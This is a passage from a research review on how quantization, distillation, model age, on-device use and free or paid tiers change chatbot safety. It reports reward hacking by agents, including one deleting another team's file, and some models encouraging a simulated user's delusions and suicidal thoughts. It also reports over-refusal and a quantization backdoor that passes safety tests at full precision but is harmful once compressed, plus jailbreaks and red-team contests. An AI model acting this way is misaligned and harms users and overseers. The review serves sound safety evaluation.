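Compression to 4 bits changed the safety behaviour of two of the three models, in opposite directions. In the stress test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of prompts, compared with 18.0% for the original. On a separate set of 400 adversarial prompts, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test, and neither did any model at 8 bits.

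Kaya then built versions of the two affected models with artificial errors of the same size. Some versions used the real rounding errors in shuffled order, and others used random noise. One used the real errors with their signs reversed, so that a weight rounded down by 0.04 went up by 0.04.

| Change in harmful replies (percentage points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
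| Shuffled and random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

So the behaviour changes at 4-bit exceed those from matched noise, though less clearly for Llama, where two of the three shuffled versions also reduced compliance by 6 to 7 points. The direction of the changes depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs for every model and format. Halving or doubling the real errors changed behaviour roughly in proportion. Even the half-size errors cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points while barely affecting its fluency, which supports Kadadekar's warning about quality checks.

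The Llama copy refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were worded like harmful ones than the original did, so part of its apparent safety gain was over-refusal. The size of Qwen's change is uncertain. Based on the author's hand labels, the estimate is 19 points instead of 6, with a margin of error from 6 to 33.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, November 2026) found that compression changes different kinds of safety behaviour by different amounts in the same model. The original Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of the unsafe requests in one test, compared with 19.0% for a plain 4-bit copy, 13.3% for an 8-bit copy and 11.0% for an AWQ copy. Compliance with requests for deception rose more, from 42.7% in the original to 53.7% in the plain 4-bit copy. Each test had only 300 prompts, and the study gives no margins of error. Chance could easily produce a 4-point difference, but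 it is less likely to explain an 11-point one.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6% of unsafe requests when compressed to 4 bits, up from 56.7%. But 42% of the compressed copy's replies were repetitive nonsense, compared with 3% of the original's. Such replies may count as compliance because they aren't refusals, although they would not help anyone do harm or get an answer to a medical question.

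### Studies that found little change

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. 4-bit (NF4) compression raised the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled from 28.0% to 30.6%. At 8 bits the share fell by one point. The effect varied widely between models. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 18.5 points at 4 bits, while half of the models showed no significant change.

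Over-refusal also moved in both directions. After compression to 4 bits, the share of harmless requests refused rose by 22 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Compression hardly changed the behaviour of ordinary models in *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 6.7% of dangerous prompts at full precision and 5.4% at 4 bits, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 2.2%. Qwen3-1.7B improved slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%, but a measure of how well its internal activity separated dangerous prompts from safe ones fell from 0.895 to about 0.854. *Silent Alarm* treats this drop as an early warning of a weakness that other tests might expose. That may be right, but the paper's own tests of behaviour do not show such a weakness.

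*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the memory where a model keeps intermediate results from the conversation, but not the model's weights. Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests before compression and 73.1% at 4 bits, but only 13.4% at 2 bits. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 65.3% before compression to 76.6% at 3 bits, then fell to 34.7% at 2 bits. An increase in refusals at one level of compression therefore does not mean that further compression will be safe.

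All these results concern harmful requests. There is much less evidence on bad advice, which hurts the user more directly. Twagirayezu and Mitra tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions. With 8-bit GPTQ compression, no multiple-choice score fell by more than 1.9%. At 4 bits, the results depended on the model and the task. Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as before on multiple-choice diagnosis, but its score for open-ended health conversations fell from 0.49 to 0.38. The drop in the conversation score is more worrying, because someone who asks a phone about a safe dose of paracetamol is having an open-ended conversation.

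Qwen2.5-7B's score for emergencies fell by about a quarter after compression, from 0.29 to 0.21. This is weaker evidence, because the test had only 19 conversations, each model graded its own answers, and another model's score rose by 9%. Qwen2.5-7B also refused fewer harmful medical requests when compressed to 4 bits, with its refusal rate falling from 37.3% to 30.7%, although it had kept its accuracy on multiple-choice questions better than most models. Llama 3.1 8B refused slightly more often after compression.

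### Why the results disagree

The compression method explains part of the disagreement. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 62 to 68 points under AWQ and GPTQ in Kadadekar's study, but by less than half a point under NF4 in Abbas and colleagues' study. Both studies used 4-bit compression and drew harmful requests from the same public collection, AdvBench.

Two files made from the same model with the same method can also differ in safety. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each cut the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B by more than 20 points. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ lowered compliance with harmful requests by 5 points. The two researchers used different software to make the files and different prompts to test them. Conversion can also go wrong, and Kaya excluded a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B because it was so badly broken.

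Model size matters less consistently. In Kadadekar's table, the falls shrink from over 60 points in the 1B Llama to about 20 in the 3B Llama and 12 to 16 in Mistral 7B, which suggests that larger models can tolerate more rounding error. But in Abbas and colleagues' study, one of the two largest models lost the most refusals. Larger models may hold up better on average, but size doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will do.

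The measured effect of compression also depends on how refusals are counted. Abbas and colleagues first counted them with a list of typical phrases, but the list found only a third of the refusals in a sample they checked by hand. It missed one model family's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. With a corrected list, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After calibration against human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, of which only 2.6 points were harmful answers. The rest were replies that neither refused nor helped. The 2.6-point rise in harmful answers is the relevant figure for a safety gap as defined here. It depends on the assumption that human labels relate to automatic ones in the same way before and after compression, and an error of 2.6 points in that assumption would erase the rise or double it.

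The results also depend on the difficulty of the test. Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful in Kaya's stress test but not on the adversarial prompts, while Llama 3.2 3B did the reverse. A study that used only one of these tests would have missed the change in one of the models.

In almost every study, compressing a model to 8 bits appears to leave its safety behaviour largely intact. The exception is *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.3% of test requests before compression and to between 10.5% and 41.7% at 8 bits, depending on the method. Three of the four methods tested retrain the model while compressing it, and retraining can weaken safety behaviour by itself. The fourth, AWQ, does not retrain the model and produced the 10.5% rate. That is still far higher than other studies found at 8 bits, and the difference remains unexplained.

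Together, these studies support a modest version of the second premise for quantization. A good 8-bit copy is usually about as safe as its original. A 4-bit copy is often slightly less safe and occasionally much less safe, and users can't reliably tell which from its format or quality scores. Because the average effect is small, the main danger for users is unknowingly getting a much less safe copy.

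### Small and distilled models

A small model can be less safe than a larger one even before compression. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 at full precision. The 1.7B model gave harmful answers to 20.4% of dangerous prompts, the 4B model to 4.8% and the 8B model to 6.7%. Going from 4B to 1.7B added about 16 percentage points, while 4-bit compression added nothing at any of the three sizes. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, 28.0 of the 30.6 points at 4 bits were already present before compression. If these models are typical, a phone owner's extra risk comes mostly from the model's small size and much less from compression.

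Training, however, affects refusal rates at least as much as size does. The five similarly sized models that Twagirayezu and Mitra tested refused between 10% and 75% of harmful medical requests at full precision. The two models with the lowest rates had been trained on large amounts of medical text, but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

The same reasoning applies to distillation, because a student model is trained to imitate its teacher only on a particular set of prompts. If the set includes harmful requests that the teacher refused, the student can learn to refuse similar ones. If it doesn't, the training gives the student no direct reason to refuse anything. The student can also pick up the teacher's mistakes and prejudices, since the training doesn't separate them from good answers. It has fewer parameters, so it can't hold all of the teacher's knowledge, and it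 doesn't inherit the filters that a company runs around the teacher. Developers therefore usually give a distilled model its own safety training, and the result depends on how well they do it.

*Fairness is Not Silence* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025), an audit of nine small models, supports this emphasis on training, although it measured social bias rather than refusals. The models had 0.5 to 5 billion parameters and came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Phi families. Each question described two people and asked, for example, which of them was bad with technology. Some questions gave enough information to answer. For the rest, the right answer was "unknown", and a model that named the older person was following a stereotype. The bias score is positive when a model picks the stereotyped person more often than the other, and zero when it picks both equally often.

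The Llama models showed the strongest stereotypes. The Qwen models had bias scores close to zero, but they also got most answers wrong even when the text gave the information, a combination Manduru and Domeniconi call "vacuous neutrality". Qwen's accuracy measure on the ambiguous questions was about 16% in all three sizes. A model that always chose the same one of the three options, whatever the question, would score almost exactly that, and it would show no bias because it wasn't really answering.

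The two Phi models combined low bias with high accuracy. Microsoft trained one of them, Phi-4-Mini, from scratch. Llama 3.2 3B is close to it in size, but Meta made that model by pruning and distilling larger ones and then trained it for safety. Manduru and Domeniconi conclude that training and design matter more than the number of parameters. That seems right, but the comparison can't show that distillation caused Llama's bias, because the two companies' models differ in many other ways. Compression with 4-bit AWQ also had mixed effects, reducing bias in Llama 3.2 3B but raising bias about disability in Phi-4-Mini by more than 7 points.

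All such scores need to be treated with care because very small models often answer multiple-choice questions according to the position of the options, as Abbas and colleagues report. One model they tested scored 97.5% when the right answer came first and 0.5% when it came last. On ambiguous questions from the same collection that the audit used, Llama 3.2 1B answered "unknown" 0.6% of the time under one scoring method and 47.8% under another. The audit may therefore have partly measured how small models cope with the format of the questions.

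### Repairing a compressed model

If compression has damaged a model's refusals, the people who compressed it can try to restore them. Q-resafe, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2025, does this in three steps.

First, the original model and the compressed copy answer the same prompts. The original's answer counts as the better of each pair and the copy's as the worse, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Second, a standard method called direct preference optimization trains the copy to prefer the better answers by minimising

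$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here *π(y|x)* is the probability that the copy now gives to answer *y* for prompt *x*, and *π₀* is the probability it gave before the repair. The better answer is *y_w* and the worse one is *y_l*. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the copy may move from where it started. The loss falls as the copy makes the original's answer more likely and its own earlier answer less likely.

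Third, Q-resafe changes only the weights that seem most important for safety, to preserve the model's other abilities. It scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would affect the model's answers. It then updates the highest-scoring weights, rounds the changes back to the low-bit format, and repeats the selection periodically as the model changes.

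The repair worked well on the models that Chen and colleagues tried. A 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, made with a method that also retrains the model, gave harmful answers to about 42% of test requests, compared with 0.3% for the original. The repair cut this rate to 1.8%. It left a 4-bit copy of Gemma-7B less than one percentage point above its original's rate of 9.2%. The repair took 1.2 hours on a graphics card and did not lower the Llama copy's score on a general conversation test. It worked even with prompts from ordinary, harmless conversations, probably because much of the original's safety training was still in the copy and could be recovered.

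Q-resafe worked less well under heavier compression, with harmful answers to 5.9% of requests at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. By default, it treats 60% of all weights as "safety-critical" and updates them. When Chen and colleagues limited the share to 20%, the 4-bit failure rate rose to 13.9%. For AWQ, they used a variant that keeps the critical weights at 16 bits and rounds only the rest. At the default share of 60%, a model compressed this way would average about 11 bits per weight and lose most of the benefit of compression.

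This kind of repair can only restore the safety the original model had. In a harder test, the original Llama gave harmful answers to 29.8% of requests, the AWQ-compressed copy to 37.1% and the repaired copy to 30.6%. Someone whose small model was unsafe before compression would gain little from the repair.

More recent methods try to prevent the damage instead. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety behaviour during quantization. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) shields the most important weights from rounding and tests this in Korean and Arabic as well as English. Kadadekar argues that anyone who uses such methods should still test refusals directly.

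Twagirayezu and Mitra tried to restore medical accuracy in their 4-bit models by giving them extra training on questions from one medical exam. Four of the five then did worse on that exam, and four did better on a different one. Q-resafe's published results cover two models of 7 billion parameters, both older than the current models that phones can run. Q-resafe also needs the original model and a powerful graphics card, so the owner of a cheap phone depends on someone else to run it.

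## Old and locally run models

Someone who chats with a two-year-old model file on a phone lacks two protections that ChatGPT users have: a company that filters conversations and watches them for signs of a crisis, and ongoing corrections to the model. Both are often missing together, but a user can lack only one. A model downloaded today may have the latest safety training but no filter, and an app may run an old model behind a good filter.

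### What a local model lacks and gains

OpenAI's August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 shows how much a developer can rely on safeguards outside the model. On difficult prompts about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed material 8.6% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released Sol anyway, with an extra system-level measure to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. That is a reasonable choice for a hosted product, but if Sol were downloadable, every copy would have the weakness without the added safeguard.

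Protecting teenagers depends on both the model's training and the safeguards around it. OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or act as a substitute for their real relationships. ChatGPT also limits the sensitive content that teenagers see, suggests breaks during long sessions and gives parents controls. All of these measures require some idea of the user's age. A local app without accounts has little information about age unless it asks, so even the trained behaviour may never be triggered.

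When a user in crisis writes to a hosted model, the company can display a local helpline number whatever the model replies. A model running on a phone has to recognise the crisis and recall the right number for the user's country, and small models are worse at recalling facts.

Monitoring also helps a company improve its next model. OpenAI builds some of its tests from real conversations, including ones that users flagged as containing errors. Developers get no such record when a local model gives a bad answer. If poor users relied heavily on local models, developers would learn less about how their products fail those users.

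The outer layers are imperfect. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends combining several safeguards because any one of them may fail, and says that skilled attackers given ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time. The layers may also matter less for some harms than for others. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's consumer product with OpenAI's models accessed through the API, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. One of the research assistants who graded them noted a "complete absence of protective factors" in a GPT-4o conversation in the consumer product. Another conversation, with GPT-5 through the API, "de-escalated the user's more delusional impulses". These remarks each describe a single conversation, but they suggest that the outer layer did not make up for a bad model and that a better model could manage without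 it.

In return, the owner of a local model can use it offline and without an account. Their questions never leave the phone, and no company can suspend them or withdraw the model. For someone who asks about contraception or sexuality where such questions are dangerous, this privacy is a form of safety that the formula for *U* doesn't count. Monitoring by a company would remove that privacy, but a filter that runs on the phone would preserve it.

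### A filter small enough for a phone

Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, built such a filter at Texas A&M University. They first tested seven compressed models on phones without the filter, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 from a collection called Behaviors. Three of the models, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5, gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of the requests, even though the researchers asked directly. Phi-2 and RedPajama date from 2023 and were the oldest of the seven.

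The study attributes the unsafe replies to quantization, but its main results include no uncompressed versions of the three models, which may have been just as unsafe before compression. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) makes that comparison and describes a model that refused to write a phishing message at 16 bits but wrote one at 4 bits. The 80% figure may also somewhat overstate harm, because Nakka and colleagues counted every reply that their refusal detector did not recognise as safe, which could include replies too confused to help anyone.

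The filter works in three steps:

1. A small classifier called ELECTRA, with 15 million parameters, labels the user's question as answerable or not answerable.
2. If the question is not answerable, the app returns a denial and the chat model never receives the question.
3. If it is answerable, the chat model replies as usual, and nothing checks the reply.

To train the classifier, Nakka and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 questions it could answer and 20 it could not for each of 61 categories of harm, giving 2,440 examples. The classifier therefore learned roughly how GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, separated the two kinds of question.

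Even at 32 bits per parameter, the filter takes up only about 60MB, or 2% of the size of the Gemma 4 E2B file. It added about 135 milliseconds to each question on the three phones tested, none of which was cheap when new. On average it cut unsafe answers by at least 87%, so a model that gave unsafe answers to 80% of harmful requests would do so for about 10%. It also stopped every attempt with DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides a request inside layers of fiction.

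It is much less clear how often the filter blocks harmless questions. Its reported accuracy of 94% comes from AdvBench and Behaviors, which contain only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. On examples from the researchers' own collection, which is half harmless, its rates of wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing requests were both below 3%. But ChatGPT wrote both halves of that collection, and real questions are less clear-cut. The filter might well block someone with toothache who asks how many paracetamol tablets are too many.

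The filter also doesn't protect against the failures that mainly hurt the user. It can't catch a wrong dose because it doesn't check the model's answers, and it either rejects a suicidal message or lets the small model answer it. It is therefore a fairly good substitute for a company's input filter, but it provides almost none of the company's crisis support.

A clear advantage of a separate filter is that it doesn't rely on the chat model's publisher being honest. Nakka and colleagues describe an attack in which someone publishes a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once compressed. The attack works because rounding maps a whole range of values to one number. In the earlier example, where the spacing was 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 became 0.30. An attacker can train a harmful model, then adjust its weights within these ranges until the full-precision version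 passes safety tests, while the compressed copy stays harmful. People who download the compressed copy couldn't tell this from the original's test results, but a filter in front of it would still block most harmful requests.

Other researchers are trying to avoid running a second model as a filter. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains a soft prompt, a short run of learned numbers placed before the user's text, to make the chat model behave as if it had a filter.

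### Getting the chat format right

A hosted service also formats the user's messages for the model, which local apps have to do themselves. Developers use a fixed format for both chat and safety training, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. If an app leaves out the markers or uses those of another model, the model may continue the user's text instead of responding to it, and may be less likely to refuse.

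Kaya tested 4-bit copies using each model's default format, and fixed the date that Llama's format inserts into every conversation so that runs would be comparable. The changes in refusals therefore occurred even with the correct format. An app that gets the format wrong could cause further changes.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides some direct evidence on the chat format for distilled models. It trained small models on a teacher's answers in that format. Attacks succeeded more often on the distilled models than on the same small models before distillation, in all three model families and on both sets of harmful requests. The result held when the distilled models were tested without the chat format. Removing individual markers from the format made the effect larger or smaller, but no single marker explained it across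 the families. Fixing the app's formatting would therefore not fully restore safety, at least for distilled models.

### Open-weight models as agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running programs or sending messages, so its unsafe responses can do damage before anyone reads them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst in a new set of safety tests. The tests come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, kept by the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

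The headline is an overstatement, at least for the test that attracted most attention, which measures reward hacking (cheating to complete a task). Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100MB file that another team was using. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst of the 20 tested, but two closed models did worse, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best, cheated in 0.8%.

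Cheating on a task is also different from harming a user. Gray Swan's November contest, in which 4,508 people tried to make models misbehave, tested something closer to that harm. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break, failing in 11.4% of attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%. These results fit the headline better, though they compare only the two extremes.

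On 3 December, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a separate test of agents, described in 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). Arena picked 735 dangerous requests about hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations, and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times in a sandbox without internet access. The models carried out the request in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They did so in 26.9% of runs when they began by using a tool, and in 2.1% when they began by writing a reply.

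More requests succeeded when they were repeated. MiniMax's model carried out 68.3% of the requests at least once in five tries. If the tries had been independent, the figure would have been about 95%, so the model seems to have refused some requests fairly consistently and carried out others. A hosted service could notice someone sending the same dangerous request five times and block the account, but nobody would notice this on a local model.

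Arena has not yet tested closed models in this way, so its results can't show whether open models are worse. Both tests also have limited relevance to cheap phones, because most of these agents are far too large to run on one, and people usually reach them through a company's servers, where the company can add filters. The tests do show that open-weight models vary widely in safety.

### Whether newer versions are safer

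The second disadvantage, missing later corrections, matters only if those corrections make models safer. OpenAI's August system card compares several successive default models on the same tests. In three of these tests, another model plays a troubled user over a long conversation, and the score is the share of the chatbot's replies that don't break OpenAI's safety policy.

| Simulated conversations about | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 update | June 2026 update | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
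|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.911 |
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.965 |

On self-harm, the share of unsafe replies fell from 18.4% to 3.3% by June, then rose to 8.9% when free users moved to Luna. Luna's rate was less than half that of GPT-5.3 Instant, but nearly three times that of the model it directly replaced. Subscribers' new model, Sol, scored 0.901. There was little or no progress on the other two tests, and the oldest model did slightly better than Luna on both.

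The biggest improvement came in an update to a model that kept its name. Anyone who used ChatGPT in June got it automatically. Someone with a downloaded copy of a model from the same spring would have had to learn that a better version existed and then replace the file. But they would also have avoided the decline in August, because the file on their phone would not have changed.

Health advice improved more steadily. GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and Luna scored 49.6, 51.4 and 53.3 on HealthBench, and 20.2, 22.9 and 28.7 on its hardest questions. On difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, Luna made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. The share of replies to hard prompts about eating disorders that were acceptable under OpenAI's standards for teenagers rose from 64% in June to 81%. An outdated model therefore probably disadvantages people who want medical advice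 more than the self-harm scores alone suggest.

Such series tend to exaggerate progress, because OpenAI built the safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe. Each gives unsafe answers to 50 of the same 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester makes a test from the 50 prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores zero, while the new one fails only two or three and scores about 95%. A test made from the new model's failures would reverse the ranking.

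OpenAI's tests are less extreme than this, since they simulate new conversations and even the oldest model scores 0.816. But OpenAI doesn't say which models supplied the difficult cases, so nobody outside the company can correct for the bias. Developers also use such tests to decide what to fix. The June update may have done so well partly because OpenAI had worked on the situations being tested, and some of that gain may not carry over elsewhere. The bias doesn't obviously explain the August decline, though, because it normally favours the later model.

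All of this evidence comes from one company's hosted models. The evidence on age is more limited for downloadable models. In the LiteLMGuard study, the two oldest models were among the three worst, but InternLM-2.5, from 2024, was just as bad.

### Long conversations about delusions

An independent study, *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of tests built from a company's own failures. It uses an invented user called Lee, who is depressed and withdrawn and comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Lee is based on published cases and advice from psychiatrists. The study tested each model on the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116.

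404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes large differences between an older and a newer OpenAI model. GPT-4o, released in 2024, agreed with Lee, the simulated user, that a malevolent being lived in his mirror, and suggested contacting a paranormal investigator. When Lee considered stopping his medication, it accepted his reasons and suggested that he record what he perceived without it. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, declined to write a letter telling Lee's family that the simulation was real, and offered one asking them for help instead. GPT-4o became less safe as the conversation went on, while GPT-5.2 became safer. The researchers called this change "substantial".

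OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was much safer than its older GPT-4o, but age explained little of the difference between companies' models. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out within weeks of GPT-5.2, yet Claude was among the safest and Grok and Gemini were among the worst. Grok encouraged Lee's thoughts of suicide. A person using Grok or Gemini would have been no better off than one still using GPT-4o.

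*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) lists several limitations: it covered only five models, used a script that changed with the replies, and left out delusions about the AI itself. It included only one pair of models from the same company, so it can't show that newer versions are generally better.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested more models in *DelusionEval*, using message histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They found no reliable link between a model's release date or size and how often it behaved in ways associated with delusions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four measures of delusional content. But the newer of two small Gemini models did worse than the older one on two of three measures of how far the chatbot acted as if it were in a relationship with the user. Claude Haiku 4.5, smaller and older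 than Claude Opus 4.7, did better than Opus on all three.

Together with OpenAI's scores, these results support only a weak link between a model's age and its safety, so users can't judge a model by its age alone. Developers have fixed some serious failures, though, and a user limited to an old version that still has them can be much worse off.

### How people stay on old versions

The simplest way to end up with an old model is to download one and keep it. Downloading a newer one uses data, and the phone may not have room for it. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much memory four compressed models need when they run without a graphics card. None fitted in 2GB. Qwen2.5-7B needed a device with 12GB, Qwen3-4B and an Nvidia model needed one with 8GB, and only Phi-2 fitted in 4GB. Phi-2 is the 2023 model that gave unsafe answers to more than 80%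 of harmful requests in the LiteLMGuard study.

That is partly because of which models the researchers happened to choose. Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, is newer and smaller than Phi-2, and its weights take up less than 1GB at 4 bits. Someone with a 4GB phone can therefore get a more recent model, but they would need to know that it exists. The earlier tests of that model also showed that they might still get harmful answers fairly often.

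People also stay on old versions because the apps they use do. Developers usually choose a specific model when they connect an app to a vendor, and they have to test the app again if they change it. A service that has trained its own version of an open model, as Jacaranda Health did for Swahili, has to repeat that training too. Even OpenAI kept Codex and ChatGPT Work on the July versions of Sol and Luna when it moved ordinary ChatGPT conversations to the August ones. Vendors eventually retire old hosted models, so apps that use them have to change or stop working, but an app that contains its own copy of a model can keep using it indefinitely.

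The third route is through phones. A model built into a phone's operating system may stay as it is once the manufacturer stops sending updates. For now this mostly affects people who bought expensive phones, since those were the first to have built-in models. It could affect poorer people more in a few years, when the same phones are second-hand and out of support. Their owners could still use the current version of a hosted chatbot through the browser, as long as the browser keeps working.

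Nobody knows how many people are in each of these situations. AI vendors could count part of the second group, because they see which model version each app requests, and phone manufacturers could estimate the third from their update records. Nobody can count the people who still use a file they downloaded years ago.

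## Free and paid versions of the same chatbot

Someone whose phone can't run a current local model can usually use ChatGPT for free. About 1.1 billion people use it each week without paying, so a small safety difference between the free and paid plans could affect more people than a serious flaw in a model that few download. Psychiatric researchers tested the free and paid versions in August 2025 and found a large gap in how they handled signs of psychosis. By OpenAI's own scores, the two versions are almost equal at refusing harmful requests, but the gap in their medical and factual knowledge depends heavily on the task.

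### How ChatGPT answered psychotic prompts

Shen and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT responds appropriately to people who show signs of psychosis. *JAMA Psychiatry* published their study in March 2026, and the preprint, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, gives the main results. The researchers used 79 prompts with psychotic content, based on an interview that clinicians use to identify people at risk of psychosis, and 79 control prompts without such content.

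On 28 and 29 August 2025, the researchers entered all 158 prompts into three versions of ChatGPT on its website: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and the free version. Blinded clinicians rated each of the 474 answers as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic prompts than on the control prompts. The table gives that difference as an odds ratio, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The joint analysis compares the versions in one statistical model, and the separate analyses treat each version on its own.

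| Version | Joint analysis | Separate analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 25.8 (12.5 to 53.7) | 43.4 (18.4 to 112.8) |
| GPT-5 Auto | 8.5 (3.1 to 23.8) | 9.1 (4.2 to 21.0) |
| GPT-4o | not given | 14.2 (6.1 to 37.2) |

The intervals for the two paid models overlap widely, so the study gives little reason to think that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. But GPT-5.2 did far better than GPT-4o in the 116-turn test with the simulated user Lee. Shen and colleagues rated answers to single prompts, which can't show whether a model gets better or worse as a conversation goes on. GPT-5.2 is also newer than the GPT-5 model they tested.

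In an exploratory analysis, prompts showing grandiosity or disorganised communication received inappropriate answers more often than prompts showing delusions. Perhaps the model fails to distinguish a grandiose plan from ordinary ambition, which it has learned to encourage.

### What the odds ratios mean

The odds of an inappropriate answer are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. If *p₁* is the chance for psychotic prompts and *p₀* the chance for control prompts, the odds ratio is

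$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The preprint's summary says that psychotic prompts were "26 times more likely" to get an inappropriate answer from free ChatGPT, which is a common misreading of an odds ratio. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when an outcome is rare, but the difference grows as the outcome becomes more common. If 5% of control prompts got an inappropriate answer, the odds would be 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 25.8 gives odds of 1.36 for psychotic prompts, which is a probability of 58%. Psychotic prompts would then be about 12 times as likely as control prompts to get an inappropriate answer.

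The ratios are compatible with very different rates, as this table shows for three invented control rates.

| Inappropriate answers to control prompts | To psychotic prompts, free version | To psychotic prompts, GPT-5 Auto |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 15% |
| 5% | 58% | 31% |
| 10% | 74% | 49% |

Each odds ratio compares two kinds of prompt within one version, so the free version's ratio of 25.8 does not mean that free ChatGPT was 26 times worse than paid ChatGPT. The interaction term compares the two versions. It is 0.33 (interval 0.16 to 0.68), so the odds ratio for GPT-5 Auto was about a third of that for the free version (25.8 × 0.33 ≈ 8.5). The interval excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

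Even the interaction doesn't fully establish that the paid version answered psychotic prompts better, because it also depends on the control prompts. Suppose the free version had failed on 3% of control prompts and GPT-5 Auto on 8%. The published ratios would then imply nearly equal failure rates on psychotic prompts, 44% and 43%. But it would be odd for the paid version to do so much worse on control prompts. It seems more likely that it did at least as well on them, in which case its advantage on psychotic prompts was large, as in the table.

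The separate analyses suggest a wider gap, with GPT-5 Auto's ratio about a fifth of the free version's. But there were only 79 prompts of each kind, so if a version rarely failed on control prompts, one or two more such failures would change its ratio a great deal. The free version's estimate is very imprecise, with an upper limit of 112.8. The joint estimate of one third is safer to use.

"Free" in this study meant using ChatGPT without a subscription or an account. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 earlier that month, it gave free users who signed in some access to the same model before moving them to a smaller one. The results are therefore more relevant to people who never sign in than to free users in general. Both the free and paid models have changed several times since, so the ratios can't be applied to ChatGPT today.

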